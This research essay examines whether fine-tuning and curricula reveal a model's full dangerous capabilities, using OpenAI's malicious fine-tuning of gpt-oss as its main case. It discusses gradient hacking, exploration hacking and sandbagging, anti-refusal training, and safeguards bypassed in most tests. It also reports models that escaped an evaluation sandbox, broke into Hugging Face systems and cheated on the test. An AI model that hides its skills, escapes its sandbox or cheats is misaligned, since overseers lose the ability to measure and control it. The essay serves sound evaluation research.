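The pattern in the table gives some reason to suspect that the training is at fault. The (2,0) case, $f(f(x)) + y$, needs only one permutation and a simple addition. In a separate run, GPT-3.5 had learned to apply a single permutation repeatedly. It also managed (0,2), the mirror image of (2,0). The imbalance appeared in several runs, and the experimenters could not explain it. A limit on the number of steps the model can perform would not by itself produce this imbalance.

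Adding easier variants did not solve the problem, but the experiment tested only one mixture of a few hundred examples. It did not compare different orders or much larger training sets, so it cannot show that the model was incapable of (2,2).

### Was the fine-tuning service to blame?

The experimenters trained GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI did not disclose how the service worked. A commenter found the failure surprising because earlier work had succeeded in making models do more in a single pass. Given the low price, the commenter suspected that the service used a lightweight method such as LoRA instead of training all the weights. If so, the failure might be due more to the service than to a limitation of language models. The commenter suggested checking this by putting many worked examples in the prompt.

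In reply, the experimenters reported such a check with 50 examples. The model scored about 60% on two applications of one permutation and failed even on (1,1), which it solved almost perfectly after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning service had therefore taught or brought out an ability that prompting did not. The experimenters said they had meant to bring out existing abilities, not teach new ones, but admitted that the line between the two is unclear. They also tried to train open models in full but lacked the hardware for a proper test.

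The reply shows that the service worked to some extent, but not that it worked as well as full fine-tuning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) provide indirect evidence that the service was not the whole problem. They fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o and the open model Llama 3 8B, on invented facts and then asked questions that required combining two of them. Without written reasoning, the models could do this when the two facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt, but not when they had learned the facts separately. Trouble reasoning silently therefore also occurs in a model that anyone can train directly. But the task was different, so GPT-3.5 might still have learned the permutations with another method.

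### More data, a better order and newer models

A training set of 900 examples looks very small beside later results. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small transformers to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without written steps. This question takes two lookups, or hops, and the model learned such questions from 20,000 examples. The table shows how many full-length questions it needed for longer chains:

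| Number of hops | Full-length questions only | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |

The curriculum began with two-hop questions and added longer ones in stages, keeping the earlier ones in training. The figures for the curriculum don't count the easier questions. Mixed training used the same easier questions for the same number of steps, but still needed 2 million four-hop questions. Here, changing only the order cut the number of four-hop questions needed by a factor of 20.

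This is among the strongest evidence in favour of ordering. By contrast, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues found that order made no difference, possibly because their models could write out each step. Without written steps, the network has to perform each lookup in a later layer than the one before. Yao and colleagues found that the curriculum built up these layers one stage at a time. Most of their models started from random weights, so a model with more pre-training might need less data. But in smaller experiments, pre-trained GPT-2 models also needed a lot of data.

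Newer models can do far more silent reasoning without any special training. In January 2026, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions about real facts. Subramani estimated that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do roughly four or five hops, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

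In one of Subramani's questions, the model has to work out which inventor Belgrade's airport honours, count the letters in his last name, and give the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra always answered correctly, and Sol did so 30% of the time. Astra's score fell to 70% when "Belgrade" was replaced with a description that started from the Danube, to 62% when the description started from the city of Ulm, and to 20% when it started from Einstein's birthplace, which is Ulm.

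Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that the length of the tasks models can complete without written reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take people, has been doubling roughly once a year. The limits of GPT-3.5 in 2024 are therefore weak evidence about current models. These results don't settle whether GPT-3.5 itself could have learned the (2,2) case, since nobody gave it a much larger training set or a curriculum.

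### The same chess games in a different format

Fine-tuning can also fail to fully bring out a skill that a model probably has. In a 2024 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to choose chess moves, using two formats for the games. In one, the model received all the moves so far in a single line, as in a tournament record. In the other, each move was a separate chat message.

Before fine-tuning, the share of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to just over 25%, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences among prompts that used the tournament format, and the resulting models often chose identical moves. The models that received one move per message remained clearly worse, although the games were the same.

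A closely related model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, made illegal moves at most about 0.25% of the time without any fine-tuning. None of the fine-tuned chat models matched it. This suggests that the chat model also had chess ability that fine-tuning did not fully recover, though the two models may have differed in other ways.

One reader replied that more training might have closed the gap, and suspected that the result was specific to chess because GPT-3.5 had probably seen huge numbers of games in tournament notation. Greenblatt and colleagues found a case where format mattered much less. Their model had learned to give good mathematical answers only in English with standard notation, but a few examples were enough to get good answers in Spanish with a different notation.

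Later chess results also suggest that presentation matters. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct by adding three examples to the prompt and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) used a notation that describes the current position of the pieces, so the model did not have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves. Plain supervised fine-tuning then produced a chess rating of 1788, about the level of a good club player.

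Even the labels in a training set can matter. In another experiment, a researcher fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to classify tweets as positive or negative, using a vague prompt that did not explain the task. Four versions of the training set used different labels for the same 256 tweets, including "Positive" and "Negative" in one version and "Horizontal" and "Vertical" in another. All four models could classify tweets in French. When the prompt asked for the opposite of the usual answer, only models trained with sensible labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative", ever gave it.

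### When the learning rate changes the conclusion

The learning rate can matter as much as the data. In 2026, researchers tested how easily further training removes an unwanted habit from a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. In one test, the model was told to mention elephants if a flag in the prompt was 0 and cats if it was 1, and at first it did so. They treated mentioning cats as the habit to remove. They trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, using another model's answers, which mentioned elephants. They then checked whether it would mention elephants even when the flag was 1.

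With a high learning rate, training often removed the habit. With a rate 6 to 30 times lower, the habit often survived much longer training. If 100 steps were enough at the high rate, the proportional number at a tenth of that rate would be about 1,000. In the experiments, even six times the proportional number could fail, and in some settings 50 times. Anyone who had tried only the lower rate could have concluded that the habit resisted training.

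The high rate often damaged the model's other abilities, but about 40 more examples usually restored most of the lost performance. An evaluator who rejected the high rate because of this damage might give up too early. These experiments removed habits rather than teaching skills, so the effect on a dangerous skill could be larger or smaller.

The choice of learning rate can also make training methods look more different than they are. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared plain LoRA with nine variants, several of which had seemed substantially better in earlier work. The best learning rate varied by method, and once it was tuned for each one, all ten performed within 1% to 2% of each other.

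The same problem can affect comparisons between a curriculum and a default recipe, such as the one Naïr and colleagues made with small code models. Trying several learning rates on the default recipe is usually much easier than designing a curriculum, and it can show whether a low score has anything to do with the lack of easier tasks in training.

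## OpenAI's attempt to train gpt-oss for dangerous skills (2025)

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a language model with 117 billion weights that anyone can download and retrain. Before the release, the company trained the model for biological and cyber attacks, as a well-funded attacker might, and then tested it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The trained model mostly scored below OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had rated below "High" on its scale of dangerous capability. This result contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

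Few evaluators could match OpenAI's training methods, but Wallace and colleagues did not test whether a curriculum would have raised the scores. A curriculum probably would have made little difference on the questions about biological knowledge. It might have helped more with the simulated network attacks, where every model scored zero without hints.

### An attacker with a seven-figure budget

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker who understands machine learning, has strong tools for reinforcement learning, can collect data on dangerous subjects and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, about a quarter of that total.

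OpenAI used two kinds of training. Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. It cut refusals to almost 0% while preserving the model's general abilities, so it brings out skills that safety training had hidden. Domain training rewards success on biology or cybersecurity tasks and lets the model practise with tools, such as a web browser or a terminal. OpenAI ran both with the reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models.

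OpenAI compared the trained gpt-oss with o3 and three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It did not give the other open models the same training, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them. For biology, OpenAI also had scores from human experts. It rates a model High in biology if the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

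### Biology: strong on knowledge, weak on debugging

The biology training combined web browsing with public and in-house question sets. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release. It urged OpenAI to add training data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test of finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI added a set of procedures into which o3 had inserted errors, and trained the model to spot the errors.

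The model card used the final version of gpt-oss and the paper a slightly earlier one, so their figures differ a little. Together they give this picture:

| Test | Expert baseline | Trained gpt-oss against experts | Trained gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Lower | One point higher in the paper, lower in the model card |
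| ProtocolQA: errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

Some baselines are harder to beat than others. The 80% baseline is the score of the experts' most common answers. Every model tested beat 63%, the 80th percentile of individual experts. But on ProtocolQA, no model reached even the median expert's score of 42%.

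Before training, gpt-oss scored about zero on the long answers because it refused to give them, but afterwards it scored above the expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browser, which suggests that the model already had much of the relevant skill. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests, on which the trained model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

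The shortfall on debugging matters most for the risk judgement. As METR points out, o3 had beaten the experts on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests and missed only on ProtocolQA, so that test could decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance but did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how much a better training recipe would have had to improve the results to change the classification.

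Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting, in which the model answers a multiple-choice question many times and its most common answer is taken as final. This did not improve its score on the practical-knowledge test. Voting helps only when the right answer is already the model's most common choice. If the model picks the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. The result rules out one simple way to improve the trained model's performance, but it is not evidence about other ways to train it.

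Missing knowledge may be a bigger obstacle than the order of the training tasks. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material from the pre-training text and roughly halved the amount of data from several biology sources. To test whether the halving mattered, the team gave the same anti-refusal training to o4-mini, which had been trained on the full amount. gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well in biology, so Wallace and colleagues suspect that extra pre-training on biology would bring no quick gains. They did not try it, and they say that restoring the filtered documents might raise the scores. In the *Beyond Data Filtering* experiment, plain fine-tuning taught a model a subject it had never been trained on, with far less text than this attacker could train on.

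### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

For cybersecurity, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player exploits a deliberately flawed program or system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges that were rated high-school or collegiate level or had no rating. They kept the professional challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training. They also tested the model on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes several linked steps.

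The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In the model card, the trained model came within 3 percentage points of o3. No model completed any attack on the cyber ranges without hints.

The team also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a predecessor of o3 and, separately, let it propose several next actions and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points.

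An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked can also simply try again. To estimate how often gpt-oss would have to try, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to its scores on the professional challenges:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and $\alpha$ is lower when repeated attempts tend to fail in the same way. If $p$ is 0.1 and attempts are independent ($\alpha = 1$), a 75% success rate takes about 13 attempts. With the same $p$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.5, it takes about 173. The estimate for gpt-oss was 367. An attacker privately searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not. The formula assumes the model would eventually solve every challenge, so 367 could be too low if some challenges require a skill it lacks.

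Training did little to improve gpt-oss's performance on cybersecurity tasks, although it had helped in biology. The original model never refused these tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Browsing also helped little, since the trained model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues argue that the small effect of security training is unsurprising because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to use tools over many steps.

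That diagnosis may well be right, but training can improve time management, so a low score caused by poor time management is weak evidence about the model's limit.

### From easier challenges to harder ones

OpenAI reserved the professional challenges for testing, so the experiment measures how well skills transfer from easier challenges to harder ones. A model could learn every skill needed for the 264 training challenges and still do badly on the professional ones if they require additional skills.

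Such a gap reduced performance by very different amounts in earlier experiments. Ran-Milo and colleagues' equation solver lost less than five points, but in Sun and colleagues' bouncing-ball experiment, success fell steeply two tiers above the training level. Nobody has measured the corresponding loss for gpt-oss.

The training set may also have been less useful than its size suggests. The model already did well on high-school challenges, and any it solved on every attempt may have taught it nothing. But some of the challenges without an assigned level may have been as hard as the professional ones, which would make the gap smaller than it appears from the labels.

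Such a split makes sense because a model can memorize the solutions to its training challenges, so a fair test needs new ones. Real attackers also need skills that carry over from exercises to unfamiliar systems. But OpenAI took the professional challenges from public competitions, so an attacker could train on them too. Training on a random half of them and testing on the other half would have come closer to what the assumed attacker could achieve, though the test would have been smaller and noisier.

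### Order, pace and partial credit

Wallace and colleagues report no experiment that varied the order of the tasks, how quickly difficulty rose, partial credit for incomplete solutions, or intermediate tasks between the training challenges and the test. According to the model card, they did check other training settings with colleagues inside the company and changed them where necessary, which reduces the risk that the result depends on one badly chosen learning rate.

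The cyber-range scores are the most likely to change with a different training method. Attacks on the ranges take several steps in a row, the model never completed one unaided, and its training included no ranges. In these respects, they resemble the tasks that models learned only when training included easier versions. The ranges also came in versions that supplied a rough plan or part of the solution, but the team used these only for testing. It did not train the model on them while gradually reducing the help, the method Zhu and Han used in mathematics.

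A score of zero there is also imprecise, because OpenAI ran only 30 trials for each evaluation. Thirty failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of almost 10%.

A curriculum may still matter less on the ranges than on the factory puzzles, because an intruder can often tell whether a step has worked. But this feedback helps training only if the reward depends on it.

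The order of the tasks probably mattered less on the professional challenges, because the model could already solve some of them and the training set mixed several difficulty levels. Under similar conditions, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues found that ordering tasks from easy to hard did no better than shuffling them. Adding challenges close to the professional level would probably have helped more than reordering the existing ones.

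The decision about when to stop training is more questionable. Stopping when the score on a separate benchmark levels off normally protects against overfitting, but it could also have ended the factory-puzzle run during its long plateau. The gpt-oss results give no sign that a late jump was coming, but they don't rule one out.

For protocol debugging, the quality of the examples may matter more than their order. The errors that o3 inserted may not have resembled those that scientists run into in the laboratory. Adding these examples did not raise the model to the expert baseline, but they were only one attempt at a suitable data set. Wallace and colleagues cite the small size and incomplete coverage of their training data as a reason they might have fallen short of the model's maximum performance.

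### The case for OpenAI's conclusion

The study provides much stronger evidence than a default fine-tuning run would. The team used methods that few attackers could match, and METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the work. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including tests of stronger scaffolding. gpt-oss had also been through extensive reinforcement learning before the experiment, and it already had many of the intermediate skills that smaller models had to learn from scratch. Curricula have produced their largest gains in models that almost never succeed at first.

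The best argument for releasing the weights holds even if the training method was imperfect. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how much gpt-oss would add to the risk from models that were already public. If a better curriculum could make gpt-oss more dangerous, it could probably do the same for Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. Because the team trained only gpt-oss for dangerous skills, the comparison tends to overstate the risk it added.

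This argument covers only the comparison with other open models. The claim that gpt-oss stayed below o3, and therefore below High, depends on the trained model having scored close to the highest it could. In the paper, gpt-oss already scores one point higher than o3 on the practical-knowledge test, and the model card shows a gap of only 3 points on the professional challenges. Where the gap is this small, even modest under-elicitation could reverse the ranking, though matching o3's score would not by itself make the model High.

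Wallace and colleagues also concede that judging models by added risk has a weakness if many developers do it. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so no single release seems significant, but together these increases may make later models far more dangerous than the first.

### Testing and training open models in 2026

Several later evaluations tested newer models without this kind of training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro match the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI did not tailor its elicitation to these models and estimates that its results slightly understate the models' maximum capabilities. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated the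 cyber capabilities of GLM-5.2 as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026.

Anti-refusal training would have been almost unnecessary for GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it.

Developers of closed models can get a similar effect by leaving the safeguards out. SecureBio (2026) tested an unreleased variant of OpenAI's model without its biological safeguards, alongside protected variants, and found no distinct jump in biological capability over earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). Such a test can reveal skills that refusals would hide, but it does not measure what the model could learn from further training.

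One evaluation that did involve retraining is AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), which examines whether removing dangerous data before training keeps open protein models safe. The filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but fine-tuning could sometimes restore that ability. The paper tests a safeguard rather than a particular model before release, but it bears on what happens when someone puts the missing knowledge back, a question the gpt-oss team left open.

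The closest counterpart to the cybersecurity half of the gpt-oss study is a commercial product. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had built from the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. All the improvement came from expanded reinforcement learning and artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives these results:

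| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in two hours each | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 in six hours each | 39 | 130 |

The gains were largest on the benchmarks that require a working attack. Similarly, the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

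These results weaken the argument that a heavily trained model has little left to gain, but they also fit Wallace and colleagues' diagnosis that gpt-oss failed mainly because it worked poorly over many steps. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for complex coding and long tasks as well as security, and says its cyber capability emerged faster than expected. The company did not separate the effects of the security tasks and the general training, so it is unclear which mattered more. It also did not compare different curricula or state a budget that would allow a comparison with OpenAI's assumed attacker.

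Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks for safety work. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, later found that the model could build complete cyber attacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

### How the comparison with o3 aged

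In August 2025, OpenAI could use o3 as a reference for a strong model that was still below High, but in cybersecurity o3 is now far behind the frontier. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and, after prelaunch testing, gave the same rating to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced Astra, its first model at the next level, Critical, in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

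Open models now also perform much better on cyber ranges than gpt-oss did. One of AISI's ranges simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. AISI counts completed steps, not just completed attacks, so its results can show progress that an all-or-nothing score would miss. But the step count doesn't show whether a model stalls because it lacks a security skill or because it can't sustain a long plan, and much the same problem complicates the gpt-oss results.

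A developer repeating OpenAI's comparison today would have to measure a new model against GLM-5.3. A finding that the new model added little to the existing risk would be much less reassuring than it was in 2025, because the existing risk is higher. An attacker could now train gpt-oss on solutions from far better models than the forerunner of o3 that Wallace and colleagues used, but few would, since they can download and train a much stronger model instead.

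## What evaluators can conclude when a better recipe may exist

When OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, it assumed that training had brought gpt-oss close to its best possible score. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that fine-tuning a model on the task makes a capability evaluation largely trustworthy, unless the model interferes with the training. Clymer, another safety researcher, replied in 2025 that training can fail even when the model doesn't interfere.

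### The case for trusting a fine-tuned model's score

*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) examines what a model would have to do to fool each kind of evaluation. If the evaluator only uses prompts, a model that recognizes the test can give wrong answers. Fine-tuning makes this harder because gradient descent penalizes wrong answers, whatever the model's reason for giving them.

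Hubinger puts the most trust in evaluations that randomly split a set of examples, such as multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, then train the model on one part and test it on the other. To keep a skill hidden through such training, a model would need to "gradient hack", which means thinking in ways that steer its own training. For instance, it might commit to failing badly whenever it notices that its goal has changed, so that gradient descent would tend to leave the goal unchanged. Hubinger expects gradient hacking to be so difficult that evaluators can probably trust these results until models are well beyond human ability.

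Reinforcement learning gives weaker assurance, but evaluators need it for tasks they can grade but cannot demonstrate. A model could "exploration hack" by never trying the action that would earn a reward. The training algorithm cannot distinguish this from the failures on the factory puzzles. Hubinger suggests fine-tuning the model on weak examples that people can produce, then using reinforcement learning to see whether the model can do better.

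In his analysis for Redwood Research, Clymer worries more about "boring failures" than about gradient hacking. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few of them, and they may teach the model a worse method than its own. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did, and a model trained to imitate people might lose that advantage. Gradient descent may also fail to converge. A model might be able to learn from experience over a month because it learned to do so over days, even though nobody can train it directly on month-long tasks.

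Random splitting does not help much when there are few tasks. Clymer imagines ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. One test task is to collude secretly with another AI, and the model does badly on it. The model may be hiding only that skill, in which case training on the other tasks would not have brought it out.

The curriculum experiments show another ordinary way training can fail. If evaluators randomly split a set of equally hard tasks into training and test sets, the result is target-only training, because every training task is as hard as the test tasks. Wang and colleagues' small transformer failed to learn fourfold compositions from target-only training, although it learned them from a mixture that included shorter ones. The transformer had no hidden goals to protect and could not steer its own training.

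Hubinger's argument is stronger for latent skills than for learnable ones. He defines a capability evaluation as a test of whether a model could do a task if it were trying to, and most of the experiments on password-locked models support his confidence in fine-tuning. But he also describes the biological weapons test as measuring whether the model can learn the necessary knowledge. For learnable skills, evaluators need a recipe that can teach the skill, in addition to ruling out gradient hacking.

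### What people could do and what the model might do unaided

Clymer separates two purposes of elicitation. One, human-bounding elicitation, sets an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, equipping or retraining a model. The evaluator uses a red team in place of the attackers, and the limit is credible if the red team is more capable than the attackers. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably be more numerous and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists they stand in for.

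Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on how dangerously the model might behave on its own once deployed, for example if it deliberately underperformed in the evaluation. With this method, the evaluator wants to know what skills the model already has.

Curricula matter most for the first purpose. A skill that an attacker could teach within their budget counts towards the risk even if the model lacked it beforehand. For the second purpose, a curriculum can make a model look more dangerous than it is, because it may create the skill that the evaluator then measures. Clymer points out that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever its prompt mentions 2024, which would reveal little about how it behaves without such training.

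Easier tasks may still help expose a hidden skill. Hubinger's two-stage method works only if the model can't tell which tasks people can demonstrate, since otherwise it could safely hold back on the others. A set of tasks that rises gradually in difficulty would make that boundary harder to spot, though nobody has tested this.

### Could attackers find the better recipe?

A low score is less worrying if attackers would be limited to the same poor recipe. Designing a good curriculum takes skill and many trial runs, so if a professional team cannot find one, a lone amateur probably can't either.

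But attackers have more time, and only one of them has to succeed. Suppose 100 groups work on an open-weight model over several years, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding a recipe that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Few of these groups would want to cause harm, but an attacker could use a recipe that a harmless group had published. Evaluators can read the same papers, as Clymer observes, but an open-weight model may already have been released by then. AI help with curriculum design, like that in the AutoScaffold experiment, also reduces the skill an attacker needs.

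The attacker's budget determines how many recipes they can try. The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) describes a useful example, although it is meant for protecting companies against intruders. In it, about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. At $2 per chip-hour, €1 million would pay for more than 400 training runs like the three-day ones on factory puzzles. Those runs trained a model with only 4 billion weights, however, and the same money would pay for far fewer runs on a leading open model.

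A second reply is that most people cannot train the most capable models, so skills that require training matter much less for a closed model. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku, an old, small model. OpenAI offered supervised fine-tuning of its GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement learning on o4-mini, but not on its newest models.

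This protection lasts only while the weights stay secure and the company keeps the same policy. The company may also accidentally teach the model the missing skill through further training. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models are only months behind closed ones in cyber capability. The reply therefore supports a narrower test before a closed release and a more thorough one before the company publishes weights or sells fine-tuning.

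The third reply is that many of the largest gains from better recipes came from reinforcement learning in which a program checked every attempt, and no program can tell whether a plan for growing a virus would work in a laboratory. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI has advanced fastest in cybersecurity partly because coding skills are easy to check, while biology still depends on materials and laboratories.

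This reply is weak for cybersecurity, where a program can often confirm that an attack worked. It is also weaker than it looks in other domains, because an evaluator needs some way to score the proxy task, and a program that scores it can also supply rewards for training. Experts can probably grade hundreds of attempts but not hundreds of thousands. Supervised training needs no reward, however, and Yao and colleagues' curriculum for multi-hop questions was supervised.

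Training a model on whatever a program can grade may still not reveal how dangerous the model is in practice. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they used a leading model instead of the internet alone. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly affect whether participants completed a multistage procedure. A curriculum that improves written protocols could therefore raise the evaluation score much more than it raises the risk.

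### Trying several recipes

Evaluators cannot try every recipe, but they can say whom they are imitating and what that person could spend. A stated budget should cover chip-hours, expert time, training examples and access to stronger models. The evaluators can then divide it among recipes that differ in ways likely to matter. The first run often gives some indication of what to change:

| What the first run shows | What to try next |
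|---|---|
| Almost every group of attempts fails completely | Several kinds of easier task, partial credit or a few worked solutions |
| The model learns the easy levels but not the hardest | Tasks of intermediate difficulty |
| The score is still rising at the end | A longer run |
| The model does well on training tasks but badly on new ones | More varied training tasks |
| Many attempts hit a limit on time or length | A higher limit |
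| The score is low and steady, with some successes | Other learning rates, and more tasks that the model sometimes solves |

Training on a mix of difficulty levels is a sensible early choice. It requires easier tasks but no schedule, and it produced much of the available gain in several experiments. If performance on the hardest level stays near zero, tailored schedules are worth trying next. The easier tasks should also cover different component skills, because a task of suitable difficulty can still be poor preparation for the target, as the COMPR puzzles show.

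Evaluators might save money by giving every recipe a short trial and continuing only with the best, but on the factory puzzles this would have ruled out the winning recipe during its long plateau. It is safer to give at least one promising recipe a long run, whatever its early score. Evaluators should publish the whole learning curve so that readers can see whether the score had levelled off and for how long.

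Training models for dangerous tasks also carries risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, broken into systems at the AI company Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, models in training had been coordinating exploits weeks earlier, after they received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Long training on tasks a model never solves can teach it to cheat, so a sudden rise in the score may have nothing to do with the intended skill. Evaluators need to read the successful attempts as well as count them. Barnett and Thiergart warn that giving evaluators models without safety training, or the ability to fine-tune for dangerous skills, requires strong security.

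### When the best recipe wins by luck

Trying many recipes creates the opposite error. Suppose that an evaluator tries 20 recipes and tests each on 50 tasks, and that every recipe has a true success rate of 30%. Each should solve about 15 tasks, but chance will spread the scores. If $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of tasks, the standard deviation of a score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{50}} \approx 6.5\text{ points}$$

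The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring recipe will therefore score about 42%, even though it is no better than the others. If the danger line were set at 40%, the developer would probably raise a false alarm.

The error grows with the number of recipes and shrinks with the number of tasks. The table gives the average best score when every recipe truly scores 30%:

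| Recipes tried | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 34% | 32% |
| 20 | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| 100 | 47% | 38% | 35% |

These figures assume that each recipe succeeds on a random selection of the tasks. If all the recipes tend to solve the same tasks, their scores will differ less by chance. Testing several versions of the model from each run and keeping the best adds to the problem, just as trying more recipes does.

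Evaluators can correct for this by testing the winner on fresh tasks that were not used for training or for choosing the recipe. In the example, its average score would fall back to 30%. With 50 fresh tasks, the score could easily fall anywhere from about 17% to 43%, but 500 tasks would narrow the range to about 26% to 34%. Good tasks for testing dangerous capabilities are scarce, and any that evaluators save for the final test can't be used for training.

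Luck cannot explain every improvement. A recipe with a true success rate of zero scores zero however often the evaluator tests it, so the improvement on the factory puzzles did not come from selecting a recipe that happened to score well. Similarly, one verified working attack shows that the model can produce one, whether it came from the first recipe or the twentieth.

### Checking the method on known skills

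A positive control can show how often an evaluation method misses skills a model could learn. One team teaches a model a skill, perhaps with an unusual curriculum. A second team, which doesn't know the recipe, then tries to teach the same skill to a fresh copy of the original model within the stated budget. If the second team fails, its failures on dangerous tasks are weaker evidence that the model can't learn them.

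Clymer recommends a similar stress test for models that hide skills, based on the password-locked experiments, but notes two limits. Models that researchers designed to underperform may differ from any that do so naturally. The test can also check only for performance that someone has already observed, so it cannot reveal whether higher performance is possible. The second limit applies equally to learnable skills.

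A little arithmetic shows how much controls can matter. Let $q$ be the evaluator's estimate, before training, of the chance that the model could learn the dangerous skill within the budget. Let $s$ be the share of learnable skills that the method successfully teaches. After a failed attempt, the chance that the skill is learnable anyway is

$$\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s) + (1-q)}$$

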